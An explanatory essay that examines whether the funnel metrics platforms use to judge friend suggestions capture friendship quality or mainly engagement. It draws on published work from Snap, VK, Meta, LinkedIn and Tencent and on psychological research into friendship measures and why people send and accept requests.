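# Do Friend Recommendation Metrics Measure Friendship Quality or Engagement?

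## What is friend recommendation, and what would count as a good friendship?

Friend recommendation is the feature of a social platform that suggests accounts for a user to befriend. Facebook and LinkedIn call theirs People You May Know, and Snapchat calls its version Quick Add. Platforms have an interest in making it work. *Lessons Learnt from Building Friend Recommendation Systems* (Yu, 2024) describes a user's friends as critical to engagement and retention. Engagement means logged use, such as visits, viewing time, likes and messages, and retention is the share of users who are still active after a set period. Yu leads engineering work at Snap, which makes Snapchat.

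Companies judge their friend suggestions by events their servers record, such as requests sent, requests accepted and messages exchanged, rather than by what friends use to judge a friendship, such as whether they trust each other. Whether these events can serve as a proxy for friendship quality depends on how companies generate suggestions and on what makes a friendship good.

### From millions of accounts to a first message

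Suppose Ana opens Snapchat and finds Ben, a former colleague, among the suggested friends. Platforms choose these suggestions in two stages because a network of 200 million users contains about 20 quadrillion possible pairs, far too many to examine with a large model. The first stage, retrieval, uses little computation to gather plausible candidates, and the second, ranking, uses more computation to put them in order.

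The oldest way to find Ben is to search friends of friends. The system looks up Ana's friends, then their friends, and if Carla knows both Ana and Ben, Ben is added to the pool of candidates. This works well for people who already have many friends on the platform. *Embedding Based Retrieval in Friend Recommendation* (Shi, Chaurasiya and colleagues, 2023), which draws on work at Snap, describes three limits. The method finds few people where the network still has few connections, searching a third step outwards takes too much computing time, and a list of friends of friends doesn't show how many friends Ana and Ben share or how strong those connections are.

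If Ana joined yesterday, she has no friends on which to base suggestions. A video site can show a newcomer whatever is popular, but popular strangers make poor friend suggestions, so Snap uses the newcomer's contact book instead, according to Yu. A suggestion can also come from the other person's contacts. Meta's *Facebook People You May Know AI system* (2024) lists among its signals whether the suggested person has uploaded the viewer's contact details. Ana might see Ben because he uploaded her number.

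A third route uses learned embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that places each user at a point in an abstract space, and the training procedure moves the points until friends lie near each other. Shi and colleagues used a graph neural network, a model that builds each user's embedding partly from the embeddings of that user's neighbours in the friendship graph. For a user q, a real friend i and a randomly drawn non-friend n, the model pays a penalty of

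max(0, sim(q, n) − sim(q, i) + Δ),

where sim measures how close two embeddings are. The penalty reaches zero only when the real friend is more similar to q than the stranger is, by at least the margin Δ. The system can then fetch the users nearest to Ana, however many steps away they are in the graph. In four-week experiments, adding this source to the existing ones raised the number of friendships made from recommendations by 5% to 10%, depending on the market. Its top suggestions overlapped very little with the friends-of-friends list.

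Retrieval leaves hundreds of thousands of candidates for one user. According to Yu, simple rules or a light model cut these to about ten thousand, and a deep neural network ranks those and keeps roughly the top hundred. Engineers judge the first stage by recall, the share of all relevant people it includes, and the second by precision, the share of the people shown who were worth showing. Meta describes much the same sequence for Facebook, with a last step that filters out profiles that may break its rules.

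Now Ana sees Ben's name. She may send a request (a friend-add). Ben may accept it, which is reciprocation and creates the friendship on the platform. Then they may write to each other, and if messages go in both directions within a set period, that counts as two-way communication. This sequence is the friending funnel. Each step can happen only if the one before it did, so the probability that a suggestion ends in a conversation is a product:

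P(conversation) = P(request) × P(acceptance, given a request) × P(two-way communication, given acceptance).

The product matters because a change can raise one factor and lower another. For example, one list of a thousand suggestions might produce 100 requests, 40 acceptances and 10 conversations, while another list of the same length produces 60 requests, 45 acceptances and 20 conversations. A company that counts requests will pick the first list, and one that counts conversations will pick the second. At Snap, Yu models every event along the funnel, together with the depth of interaction afterwards, in one network that learns several predictions at once. Yu calls the aim "quality friendship", and the last measure in the funnel that could represent it is how much two people interact.

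### How a person differs from a video

When a site suggests Ben to Ana as a friend, Ben also has a say. *Reciprocal Recommender Systems* (Palomares, Porcel and colleagues, 2020), a review of the research, treats this as the defining feature of a family of systems that includes dating and recruitment sites. A video recommendation succeeds if the viewer likes the video, and a suggestion of whom to follow on Twitter also depends on only one person's decision. A reciprocal recommendation succeeds only if both people respond well, so the system must estimate Ana's interest in Ben and Ben's interest in Ana, and it needs a rule for combining the two estimates.

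The rule for combining two people's predicted interest in each other affects the pair's score. If Ana's predicted interest is 0.9 and Ben's is 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.5, the same as for a pair who are both at 0.5. The harmonic mean, a common choice in the literature, gives Ana and Ben 0.18 and leaves the other pair at 0.5. It gives one-sided interest a lower score, which is what one would want for friendship.

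People also respond differently to recommended friends than to recommended videos. Viewers tend to click whatever video is at the top of the list, but Yu found no strong effect of this kind for friend recommendations among typical Snapchat users. Yu's explanation is that adding the wrong friend is much worse than watching a dull video. This is some evidence that a friend request is more deliberate than a click, but it doesn't show that the two people are close, since people can also deliberately add acquaintances.

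A friend recommendation affects both people, and the platform has a stake in it too. *Beyond Personalization* (Abdollahpouri, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the consumer who receives a recommendation, the provider of the recommended item, and the system that connects them. In friend recommendation, Ben is in something like the provider's position, except that he may not know he is being recommended. A ranking that serves several parties need not match the user's own preferences. A friend suggestion can rank high because the user wants it, because the other person is likely to accept, or because it benefits the platform.

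Yu gives an example of the platform's interest while discussing why experiments mislead. A platform can promote "churned" users, people who have stopped using it, as friend suggestions and see retention improve. Ben might be on Ana's list because he has stopped using the platform and a request from her could bring him back. Ana may be delighted to find him, but the improvement in retention would look the same if she were not.

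### Feature, label, score and metric

Discussions of what a recommendation system "optimises" tend to confuse four things. An input feature is information the model uses to make a prediction. The training label is the logged outcome the model learns to predict. The ranking score is the number the model gives a candidate. The launch metric is the number a company compares in an A/B test to decide whether to ship a change. An A/B test is an experiment that gives the changed system to some users, chosen at random.

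In *Scaling Graph Neural Networks for Friend Recommendation*, Utushkin, Ovsiannikov and D'yakonov (2026) trained a model on a graph of 194 million users and 28 billion friendships from the Russian social network VK. The model used only the friendship graph, a learned representation of each user's identity, and the user's gender, age and number of friends. The graph and identity representations contributed most to its performance, while profile attributes alone gave results barely better than chance.

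The label came from a log of past suggestions. A suggestion counted as positive if it led to a friend addition, and as negative if the user ignored or hid it. The paper describes the task as predicting acceptance but does not specify whether a pending request counts as an addition. Nothing after the addition affected the label, so a pair who became close friends and a pair who never exchanged a word were both labeled positive.

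The model learned from these examples to score each pair of users. It holds two representations of every user, one for receiving suggestions and one for being a candidate. To score Ben as a suggestion for Ana, it multiplies Ana's first representation by Ben's second. VK then uses the score as an input feature for another model, which produces the final order, so "the algorithm" could refer to either model.

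Before the live test, Utushkin and colleagues checked the score against held-out suggestions. Given one suggestion that a user added and one that the same user did not, the new model scored the added one higher about 63% of the time, compared with 56% for VK's previous system and 50% for random guessing. In the two-week live test, friend additions from recommendations rose by 16.0%, and the number of distinct users who added a recommended friend rose by 11.5%. These are the launch metrics, and here they measure nearly the same event as the label.

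Time spent in the content feed also rose, by 0.28%. The authors attribute this entirely to people with more connections receiving more content, and stress that the system ranks only friend candidates, not the feed. This evidence suggests that VK improved a friending metric and got a little more engagement with it, not that it trained its friend model to maximise viewing time. Neither metric measures whether the new friends liked each other.

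A model can also use the strength of people's ties as an input without predicting whether a new tie will be strong. Meta lists a user's recent likes, comments and shares among the signals behind People You May Know, along with the estimated strength of the suggested person's connections with current and former friends. The first signals seem to reflect engagement and the last friendship, but the model uses them all to predict whether Ana will send a request and, elsewhere in the system, whether Ben will accept it.

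*GiGL* (2025), a paper on Snap's software for training graph networks, describes how the company changed its friend recommendation model's inputs and label separately. At first the graph linked every pair of friends among recently active users. Snap's engineers then kept only the links between people who had interacted recently, because social circles change and recent contact gave better suggestions. Later they trained the model to predict new friendships formed over the following days, still using the graph of recent interactions as input. Neither the input, which recorded engagement, nor the label, which recorded new friendships, measured whether those friendships were good.

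### What makes a friendship good

Kaufman, Perez and colleagues (2022) write in *Friendship Network Satisfaction* that researchers mostly agree that friendship is a voluntary, mutual and enjoyable personal relationship. The agreement ends with this broad definition, which covers everyone from a near-sibling to a pleasant acquaintance. Aristotle described three kinds of friendship, based on goodness, pleasure and usefulness, and modern questionnaires have divided it into four, six or eight dimensions.

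The most widely used starting point is tie strength, which the sociologist Mark Granovetter introduced in "The Strength of Weak Ties" (1973). He defined it as a combination, probably linear, of the time two people spend on the tie, its emotional intensity, its intimacy (mutual confiding), and the services they do for each other. *Predicting Tie Strength With Social Media* (Gilbert and Karahalios, 2009) describes how different researchers later added the shape of the surrounding network, emotional support such as advice on family problems, and social distance, for instance in education or political affiliation.

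Only one of Granovetter's four components, time, has an obvious counterpart in a server log, and the log covers only time spent on the platform. Gilbert and Karahalios note that researchers have also used simple substitutes for tie strength, including whether communication goes both ways, how recent it is, how frequent it is, and whether two people have at least one friend in common. A platform that counts two-way messages is therefore using a measure with precedent in research, but that precedent doesn't establish whether the measure is a good one.

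Psychologists have measured friendship quality by asking the friends. *Measuring Friendship Quality During Pre- and Early Adolescence* (Bukowski, Hoza and Boivin, 1994) presents the Friendship Qualities Scale, which covers five aspects of a child's relationship with a best friend: companionship, conflict, help, security and closeness. A count of messages would not identify conflict, because two people who are quarrelling may write to each other as much as two people planning a holiday.

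The McGill Friendship Questionnaire asks what a friend does for the respondent. Its 30 statements cover six functions, and Kasik, Jámbori and colleagues (2024), in *Friendship Functions in Adolescence*, give a sample of each:

- stimulating companionship: the friend makes me laugh
- help: the friend helps me when I need it
- intimacy: I can tell the friend my secrets
- reliable alliance: the friend would want to stay my friend even if we fought
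- self-validation: the friend makes me feel smart
- emotional security: the friend helps me calm down when I'm nervous

Respondents rate how often each statement holds, from never to always.

Researchers can also ask a single question. Gilbert and Karahalios brought 35 people into a laboratory, showed them a random selection of their Facebook friends, and had them move a slider to answer "How strong is your relationship with this person?" for each one. They collected ratings of 2,184 friendships, about 62 per person in half an hour, which would be impossible with a 30-item questionnaire. But a single answer does not show why a relationship is strong, or whether two respondents mean the same thing by "strong".

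Participants in the same study also answered four other questions about each friend, and their answers show why closeness cannot be the only standard. Ratings of relationship strength correlated fairly strongly with how people would feel about asking the friend for a loan of $100 or more (0.69, where 1 would be perfect agreement), but much less with how helpful the friend would be in a job search (0.45). Someone can be useful without being close because, as Granovetter argued, acquaintances move in other circles and bring news that close friends do not have. Later research found that weak ties help job-seekers, though those from poorer backgrounds often rely heavily on strong ties.

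Closeness also does not fully determine whom people confide in. Kaufman and colleagues cite research in which most people, asked with whom they discuss their most important problems, named someone other than a best friend, because that person knew more about the subject or happened to be available. Weaker ties matter for friend recommendation in particular. Gilbert and Karahalios suggest that more distant acquaintances of a user's friends may make better candidates, since the user is less likely to have turned them down already. If Ana's best friend is close to a cousin, for example, Ana has probably met that cousin and chosen not to add them.

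So a suggestion that leads to a useful acquaintance should not count as a failure. A fair friending metric should rise when the two people would say that their connection is close, supportive, trusting or lasting, or at least worth having, and stay the same when they would not.

That standard is a matter of construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is supposed to capture. A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of the thing one cares about. For example, a teacher who wants to know how much a child reads might use library loans as a proxy. The count has some validity if it agrees with the child's reading diary and is higher for keen readers than for reluctant ones. It has less if it mostly depends on how near the child lives to the library, or if children borrow books without reading them. The teacher needs other evidence about reading to find this out,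 because counting loans more accurately would not help.

Friendship scales also have to pass tests of this sort, and they do not always pass outright. Bukowski and colleagues found that children gave higher ratings to friends who named them back than to friends who did not, and higher ratings to friendships that lasted than to ones that ended, as a measure of friendship quality should show. The results were weaker when Kasik and colleagues gave the McGill questionnaire to 304 Hungarian adolescents. The answers did not fit the expected six-part structure. On one standard index of fit, where researchers look for at least 0.9, the versions scored between 0.79 and 0.86. The six functions re-emerged in a looser analysis after the team dropped four items. The sample was small, and the team suspects that a questionnaire written with same-sex friendships in mind suits friendships between boys and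 girls less well. In the study *Friendship quality*, the six scales did better with adults in Brazil. These problems do not disqualify the questionnaires, but they do show that the scales are imprecise, so a platform's metric should not have to match any one of them exactly.

Friendship quality, engagement and wellbeing are distinct. Friendship quality describes a relationship, as judged by the two friends. Engagement describes people's use of a product, which the company measures from its logs. Wellbeing describes a person's life as a whole, and is assessed with measures such as loneliness, mood and life satisfaction. Any combination of high and low levels of the three is possible. For example, two neighbours who have supper together every week may have an excellent friendship but never message each other, and someone with one excellent friend may still be lonely.

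They are linked. Kaufman and colleagues cite studies in which people who were more satisfied with their friendships reported greater wellbeing, even after the researchers controlled for the number of friends. This gives some reason to doubt that a longer friend list is an improvement in itself. But this is an association, and it could partly run the other way, since contented people may rate their friends more highly.

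## Which outcomes do platforms reward: requests, acceptances or conversations?

A company has to decide which step of the friending funnel it most wants to reward, and its decision affects whom people see.

Suppose Snapchat has room to show Ana one more person. Chris is popular and good-looking, and she has never met him. Alex was in her year at school and accepts almost everybody. Ben is the former colleague, whom she liked but hasn't thought about for a while. Multiplying the probabilities of the three steps, as before, gives the chance that a suggestion ends in a conversation. Here are some invented numbers:

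| Suggestion | Ana adds | Accepts, if Ana adds | They communicate, if friends | Chance of a friendship | Chance of a conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chris | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.016 |
| Alex | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.024 |
| Ben | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.042 |

Ana sees Chris if Snap rewards requests, Alex if it rewards friendships, and Ben if it rewards communication. These three rankings would differ even if every number in the table were exactly right, so better prediction would not remove the difference.

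A company can also reward several events at once, as Snap does in the ranking model that Yu describes. But a ranking needs a single number for each candidate, so somebody has to decide how much each event counts. Suppose the score is

P(request) + P(friendship) + w × P(conversation).

With w = 1, Alex scores 0.56, Chris 0.50 and Ben 0.21. Ben ranks first only when w exceeds about 21, meaning a conversation counts about 21 times as much as a request. Conversations are rare, so they have little influence on a score unless their weight is large. Snap's model predicts both conversations and depth of interaction, but Yu does not define that depth or publish the weights, so we don't know how much conversations affect the ranking.

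### Snapchat and the word "quality"

Snap's researchers have written a series of papers on friend recommendation, and the outcome they report has shifted over time to later steps in forming a friendship. The earliest, *Graph Neural Networks for Friend Ranking in Large-scale Social Platforms* (Sankar, Liu and colleagues, 2021), introduces GraFRank, a graph neural network for ranking possible friends. The researchers trained it on the friendships that Snapchat users formed during seven days, then tested it on the friend requests that users sent over the next four, whether or not the recipients accepted them.

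For each friend request in the test, the model had to pick out the recipient from among 10,000 randomly chosen users. In the smaller of the study's two countries, GraFRank placed the recipient in its top 50 about 75% of the time. The kind of model that Snapchat then used for Quick Add did so 60% of the time.

GraFRank used engagement as one of its inputs. The model had 79 features for each user, including their profile, the topics they viewed, their recent friend requests and how much they interacted with friends. Six more features recorded how much each pair of existing friends communicated. Removing those six lowered the success rate from 75% to 72%. Knowing which friends a user talks to therefore helps to predict whom they will add next, though the model kept most of its accuracy without that information.

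Sankar and colleagues then repeated the test on two narrower outcomes: friendships that the other person accepted, and friendships that led to two-way communication. They present these as measures of "friendship quality", on the grounds that platforms often encourage friendships that lead to more engagement later. By this definition, a friendship is good to the extent that it leads people to use the product. The measures may pick out many of the same friendships that the friends themselves would choose, but the researchers did not ask them.

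The choice of outcome seems to make little difference in these results, but they come from an easy test. GraFRank found the right person 75% of the time for requests, 78% for accepted requests and 79% for friendships with communication, and all eight models in the comparison finished in the same order on each outcome. However, each model only had to tell the real friend from random strangers. Snapchat has the harder task of choosing between Alex and Ben, who both know Ana. A model that is excellent at rejecting strangers may still be poor at predicting which acquaintance she will talk to.

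The GraFRank tests used past data, but later papers from Snap's teams report experiments on live users. *Robust Training Objectives Improve Embedding-based Retrieval in Industrial Recommendation Systems* (Kolodner, Ju and colleagues, 2024) trains the retrieval model on extra tasks, such as reconstructing user features hidden from it. Predicting who is friends with whom is still the main task and has by far the most weight.

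Kung, Fan and colleagues changed the search but not the model in *Improving Embedding-Based Retrieval in Friend Recommendation with ANN Query Expansion*. To find suggestions for a user, Ana, their system looks near the embeddings of five of her friends instead of near her own. Ana's friends may include unconnected groups of colleagues, relatives and old schoolmates, and a single point in the embedding space represents such a mixture badly.

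| Work at Snap | What the model learned to predict | What the team reported | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Whether two users are friends | Friendships made from suggestions | +5% to +10%, depending on the market |
| Kolodner and colleagues | Whether two users are friends | New friends made | Up to +5.45% overall, +1.91% for users with few friends |
| Kung and colleagues | Whether two users become friends the next day | Friends made with communication | About +11% |

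All three models learned from friendships, but Kung and colleagues judged the results by the communication that followed. A company can train a model on one outcome and use another to decide which version to launch. Snap's engineers try several versions and keep the ones that lead to more communication. This gradually shifts the system towards communication even though the model isn't trained to predict it, but more slowly than training on it directly would.

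The metric "friends made with communication" counts cases where Ana adds Ben after Snapchat suggests him, Ben adds her back, and he then begins "qualified interactions" within a certain number of days, which the team does not specify. The team's examples of communication are chatting and viewing a friend's content, so Ben could apparently satisfy the metric without ever writing to Ana, by watching her story, a set of photos and clips she shares with all her friends. The metric therefore seems to require less than messages in both directions.

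Kung and colleagues say that the metric indicates a high-quality friendship, and that the two people are probably friends in the real world. In their conclusion, they call the same results improvements in "friending engagement metrics". Both descriptions fit, since the metric records use of the app between two people who have just become friends on it. The paper contains no survey or other outside check that could show whether the metric also reveals something about their friendship.

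Sankar and colleagues found that most Snapchat users sent a direct message or picture to only about 10% to 20% of their friends over a month. If new friendships follow a similar pattern, a company that counts only new friends who communicate will count far fewer than a company that counts all new friends.

The experiments also suggest that a change can improve this metric without using any information about how close people are. Kung and colleagues tested three versions in turn, each on about 10 million users per group. The first version, which chose Ana's five friends at random, raised friends made with communication by 7.7%. Choosing recent friends added another 1.7%, and a mixture of selection rules added 1.6%. Most of the gain came from looking in more of Ana's social circles rather than from choosing the friends more carefully.

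*GiGL*, the paper on Snap's graph software, covers more than 20 launches in friend recommendation over two years. Snap's engineers reported gains of 8.9%, 5.8% and 10.8% from replacing the graph of all friendships with a graph of recent interactions, and gains of 2.2% and 1.8% from training on newly formed friendships. They describe these figures as highlights from several core business metrics, including new friends made, suggestions that lead to friendships with two-way communication, and savings in daily computing costs, but they don't say which figure belongs to which metric. The graph of recent interactions was also much smaller and cheaper to process, so one of its three gains might be a saving in computing costs.

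The same engineers list viewing time, total time on the platform and subscriptions as the core metrics for Snap's video recommendations. In its published work, at least, Snap judges friend suggestions differently, by friendships and by what new friends do with each other. This counts against the simplest form of the suspicion that friend recommendation is designed to maximise screen time. The engineers also mention ignored suggestions and blocked users as possible negative examples for future training. Blocks would give a model some information about friendships that went wrong, which it can't get from additions alone.

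### VK and Facebook stop at the friendship

VK's system rewards an earlier event, the friend addition, which Utushkin and colleagues used both as the label and as the main result of their live test. In the example, the label favours Chris if an addition means a request and Alex if it means a completed friendship, so it does not favour Ben under either meaning.

The VK team took the label's definition from its existing final ranking model so that the new model would train on the same sort of pairs it would later score, not because it thought additions were the best sign of a good friendship. This is a sensible engineering reason, and it also shows how an outcome can persist in a system for years without anyone asking again whether it is the right one, since each new component has to fit the components around it.

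Meta describes Facebook's system in less technical terms but names more outcomes. Its page on People You May Know, dated 13 December 2024, says the system scores each profile by how likely the viewer is to engage with it. Of the seven predictions the page lists, three are about whether the viewer will send a request and three are about whether the other person will accept it. Each set of three has one prediction for people who have more than 60 friends or use Facebook daily, one for people who have fewer than 60 friends and don't use it daily, and one for people in the United States.

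Meta's seventh prediction differs from the others. It is the likelihood that the viewer will send a request and then send more from the same carousel, the row of suggested profiles that users swipe through. Suppose Ana would add Ben and close the app, but a different suggestion would lead her to add five people in a row. A system that rewards this outcome has a reason to show her the second suggestion first. This may help a newcomer find many real friends quickly, but the outcome reflects how long Ana keeps using the feature much more than her relationship with any one person.

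The signals Meta uses to predict acceptance also show that it depends on the suggested person's availability. Meta considers how long ago that person was last active, how many requests they have waiting, and how often they have accepted requests before. These signals are reasonable, since Ben can't accept a request he never sees. But they mean that Ben could move up Ana's list because he opened Facebook this morning, with no change in how well they know each other.

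Meta lists no prediction about messages between new friends, but Facebook may still consider them. Meta says that the page covers "some of the significant predictions" and that its models change frequently. It does not state how it combines the predictions or which results decide whether it ships a change. Other companies may also use outcomes that are missing from their public documents, since a paper about one model need not cover every filter and metric around it.

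### LinkedIn rewards the activity that a connection brings

LinkedIn's engineers have discussed the choice of metric more openly. Hema Raghavan, who worked on the company's recommendations, presented *Building Near Realtime Contextual Recommendations for Active Communities on LinkedIn* (2018) at a software conference. Her slides start from the "true north", the goal a metric should stand for, which she gives as "Engaged members with High Quality Connections". She then proposes that LinkedIn count invitations "sent and accepted" instead of invitations sent.

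In the example, this change puts Alex first instead of Chris. It also stops a team from easily raising its numbers by filling the page with famous people, who would attract many invitations but never reply. LinkedIn's model predicted whether two members would connect. Its inputs included the probability that one would send an invitation and the probability that the other would accept it.

Raghavan's score starts with the probability that two members will connect. She then adds a term for the probability of a conversation once they are connected. "Conversation" in these slides seems to refer mainly to posts and the responses to them. She reasons that members who get more responses to their posts will post more often, and that this leads to long-term engagement. LinkedIn can therefore suggest a connection because it would make the network more active.

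The QCon organisers' summary of the talk *Nearline Recommendations for Active Communities @LinkedIn* describes work on predicting how a new connection between two members will affect "the overall activity of our ecosystem". Among these companies, this is the clearest case of friend suggestions that aim partly at engagement, though LinkedIn may well have changed its objective since 2018. Raghavan reports that making the suggestions respond faster produced one of the largest improvements in connections across the site, but gives no percentage.

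*Heterogeneous Influence Maximization in User Recommendation* (2025) describes a system from the Chinese company Tencent that suggests whom a player should invite to an event in a shooting game. The system considers how likely the player is to invite someone, how likely that person is to accept, and how likely the invitation is to spread further. In one event, compared with a ranking by "intimacy", it raised the share of invited players who logged in the next day by 14.83% and the share who went on to invite others by 10%.

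This is a direct comparison between ranking people by some measure of closeness and ranking them by how far the activity will spread. The second ranking did better on spread and return visits, the company's measures. The result shows that ranking for the two goals can produce different recommendations, but not which ranking the players would have preferred. It also concerns game invitations rather than friendships, and a player may be happy to receive an invitation from an acquaintance.

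### Why companies chose these events

The simplest reason is that the events arrive quickly and in large numbers. Ana sends a request within seconds of seeing a suggestion, and the server records it at no extra cost. VK had 1.4 billion training examples from three years of suggestions. People would need about 11 million hours to rate that many pairs at the pace of Gilbert and Karahalios's laboratory friendship ratings. A company could learn something about friendship quality from fewer ratings, but it needs a lot of examples to train a large model.

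Platforms also benefit from outcomes they can measure quickly, because social networks change. Sankar and colleagues found that GraFRank performed about as well when trained on seven days of new friendships as on a month of them. To learn which friendships last a year, they would have had to wait a year for each result, and by then many of the users and much of the app would have changed.

Events further down the funnel are rarer, which makes them harder to use. If Snapchat showed Chris, Alex and Ben to people like Ana 1,000 times each, it would see about 800 requests, 390 friendships and 82 conversations. A model that predicts whether new friends will have a conversation could be trained only on the 390 pairs who became friends. Experiments would also need more data, because the number of suggestions needed to detect a given percentage improvement grows roughly with (1 − p)/p, where p is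 the rate of the event. The average rate is 0.27 for requests and 0.027 for conversations, so a test on conversations would need about 13 times as many suggestions as a test on requests.

This rarity explains why a small platform might settle for counting requests, but it is less of a reason for a large one to do so. Snap's experiments had 10 million users in each group, enough to measure communication well. Rarity better explains why Snap's models still learn from friendships than why any company chose its launch metric.

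The other reason is commercial. Sankar and colleagues introduce friend suggestion as a way to improve connectivity, retention and engagement, and Yu says much the same. Having friends on a platform gives people a reason to come back. Each new friend also adds content to look at, which is how VK's team explains its rise in feed time. A platform can benefit from this even if Ana barely knows the friend, as long as he posts.

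Facebook's early growth team aimed to get each new user to seven friends in ten days, according to Chamath Palihapitiya, who led the team. The target was easy to understand, and the team could see within ten days whether it was succeeding. But the target specified only a number and a deadline, so a new user who added seven people they barely knew from school would have met it just as well as one who added seven close friends.

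LinkedIn has used a similar threshold. Raghavan lists more members reaching 30 connections among the benefits of faster suggestions. She writes on one slide that high-quality, relevant connections matter, but the chart on that slide has the number of connections on its horizontal axis. It is easy to confuse the number of connections with their quality. If members with more connections stay longer, a company has a good reason to want more connections, but it still knows little about which ones made the difference. Some members may have made many connections because they already liked the site.

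### The case that these events find real friends

The companies can answer the charge that they only care about activity by saying that they help users find people they already know. Snap says it is trying to help people discover their "real-life friends" on Snapchat. Kung and colleagues describe the purpose of Quick Add and LinkedIn's People You May Know as suggesting people to whom the user is already connected outside the app. Ana and Ben became friends at work. On this view, Snapchat only has to recognise that they know each other, not create their friendship or judge how good it is.

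The funnel provides good evidence for that narrower job. Ana has to recognise Ben or at least want to know him, Ben has to agree, and one of them has to get in touch. Strangers can pass all three steps, but they will fail more often than people with a shared history. Each step also makes an accidental result less likely. Ana might send a stranger a request by mistake, but this is unlikely to lead to a week of messages.

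The companies can also point to benefits. Yu cites LinkedIn research in which members with at least 13 connections at companies other than their own moved to their next job 22.9% faster than members without them. This fits Granovetter's argument that acquaintances can be useful without being close, but it is weaker evidence that suggestions cause the benefit. People often add contacts because they are looking for a new job, and people in industries where job changes are common will collect outside contacts anyway.

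Evidence that two people know each other doesn't show that their friendship is good, but Kung and colleagues claim that the same metric shows both. Ana also knows her former landlord in real life. If Snapchat suggests him, she may add him out of politeness, he may accept, and they may exchange a dozen messages about her deposit.

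## Does an accepted request show that two people are friends?

Ben's acceptance of Ana's request is evidence of friendship only if people accept their friends more readily than they accept everyone else. In general they do. Krasnova, Koroleva and Veltri (2010), in *Investigation of the Network Construction Behavior on Social Networking Sites*, asked 229 students at an American university how likely they were to accept a Facebook request from various people, and how likely they were to search for the same people and send a request themselves. These are the average answers, from 1 (very unlikely) to 7 (very likely):

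| The other person | Accept a request | Send a request |
|---|---|---|
| Someone they know well, such as a good friend from childhood | 6.1 | 5.4 |
| Someone they know slightly, such as a person they once talked to at a party | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Someone they don't know, such as a person with whom they share one mutual friend | 2.9 | 2.2 |

The students clearly distinguished friends from strangers, but they distinguished friends from acquaintances less sharply, since 4.5 is above the midpoint of the scale. At every level of familiarity, they were also more willing to accept a request than to send one. A new friendship on a platform may therefore show only that one person wanted the connection enough to send a request and the other didn't mind it enough to refuse.

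### Why people send requests

Students were more likely to send requests to acquaintances and strangers if they valued a long friend list, thought that adding people was normal on Facebook, or felt in control of their privacy. Weak evidence also suggested that they added acquaintances for practical benefits, such as hearing about jobs. A useful acquaintance can be worth having, so the hope of practical benefits is not a reason against counting requests. Wanting a longer list is more of a problem, because adding almost anyone serves that purpose.

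The wish to have more friends on a platform may be strongest among newcomers. For *People you may ignore*, Cardozo (2019) interviewed eight people who had used social media for about ten years. They recalled adding acquaintances and even strangers early on, often because having many friends made them look popular at school. "I felt like I needed to have more friends," said one. By the time of the interviews, most of them ignored friend suggestions. Eight people are too few to show how common this is. Newcomers are also the users platforms most want to connect. Facebook, for example, had a target of seven friends in ten days.

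A suggestion also makes it easier to send a request. Krasnova and colleagues asked students whether they would "search for and send" one, but People You May Know removes the need to search. Users may therefore add a suggested person for a weaker reason than the survey implies, though Yu's evidence from Snapchat suggests that they still give it some thought. A few requests are mistakes. Rashtian, Boshmaf and colleagues (2014), in *To Befriend Or Not?*, interviewed 20 Facebook users, one of whom had accidentally sent a request from her phone because the button was next to the one for messages.

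The lack of a request also doesn't show that two people aren't close. Students were less likely to send requests to people they knew well if they expected a longer friend list to make them watch what they posted. Relatives and colleagues can be an awkward audience, and one student had left out an 18-year-old cousin for this reason.

The other people on a list also affect whom a member invites. In *Structural Diversity in Social Recommender Systems*, Huang, Tiwari and Shah studied a month of suggestions from LinkedIn's People You May Know. They checked which of the two to six people shown together to a member were already connected to each other. Members sent more invitations per suggestion when those people formed fewer separate clusters and had more connections among themselves. The pattern was the same for contacts from members' own address books, so LinkedIn's ranking model probably didn't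 create it.

The team's explanation is that one invitation leads to another. If Ana sees five people from her old office and knows one of them, she probably knows the rest. This fits the companies' claim that they suggest people whom users already know. But it also means Ana can send many invitations to a tightly knit group because she recognises everyone in it, whether or not she is close to any of them.

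Huang and colleagues then measured engagement by whether members visited LinkedIn on at least a set number of days a week. They examined members' existing networks of 10 to 50 connections rather than the sets of suggestions. In the initial analysis, as with invitations, members whose connections formed more separate clusters were less engaged. However, this analysis counted a contact who knew none of the member's other contacts as a cluster of one. Suppose Ana's ten connections are four colleagues who all know each other, four schoolmates who all know each other, and two people who know none of the others. She has four clusters, but only two if the team drops the two isolated contacts. When the team removed loosely attached contacts like these, the trend reversed, and members with more clusters were more engaged.

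Invitations and engagement therefore show different patterns only on the trimmed measure. If that measure better counts people's social circles, the sets that attract the most invitations tend to come from one circle, while the most engaged members have several. This is some reason to doubt that the two outcomes always favour the same suggestions, but it is far from proof. The team did not track how often people returned after receiving different suggestions, and people who like LinkedIn may connect with people from more parts of their lives. The team also counted invitations without checking who accepted them.

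### Why people accept them

None of the motives that Krasnova and colleagues measured helped predict whether a student would accept a request from someone they knew well. Knowing the person was usually enough. With acquaintances and strangers, students were more likely to accept if they felt obliged to (agreeing, for example, that it is rude to reject a request) or thought accepting was the custom on Facebook. Those who valued a long friend list were also more likely to accept strangers. Together, the motives explained 3% of the variation in students' willingness to accept people they knew well, and 23% for strangers. Acceptance seems to depend more on the manners and habits of the person accepting as the relationship gets weaker.

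The same team interviewed 16 students, and one recalled, "I rejected someone and then they bumped into me and it was horrible." *How Does Facebook Retain Segregated Friendship?* (2021) describes how Facebook tells senders when someone accepts their request but not when someone deletes or ignores it, which does little to reassure people who expect to meet the sender again. Another student accepted relatives' requests so that they wouldn't be angry, then deleted the relatives the next day. A company that treats every acceptance as a success would include these.

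Several of the people whom Rashtian and colleagues interviewed also accepted requests from people they didn't want as friends, because they couldn't bring themselves to say no. Others accepted so they could look at the sender's profile, then decided whether to keep the new friend. Curiosity had no clear effect on acceptance in the student survey, so it may matter less than the interviews suggest. Some interviewees accepted requests by mistake, including one who was in a hurry and accepted a stranger with the same name as a friend.

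Before interviewing 20 participants, Rashtian's team arranged for each to receive two friend requests, one from a real user and one from a profile made up for the study. Five accepted at least one. In a follow-up survey of 397 people, 62% said they had strangers among their Facebook friends. *How Does Facebook Retain Segregated Friendship?* cites an earlier experiment in which 35% of users accepted requests from bots. Requiring people to accept requests therefore doesn't reliably keep out strangers, including dangerous ones.

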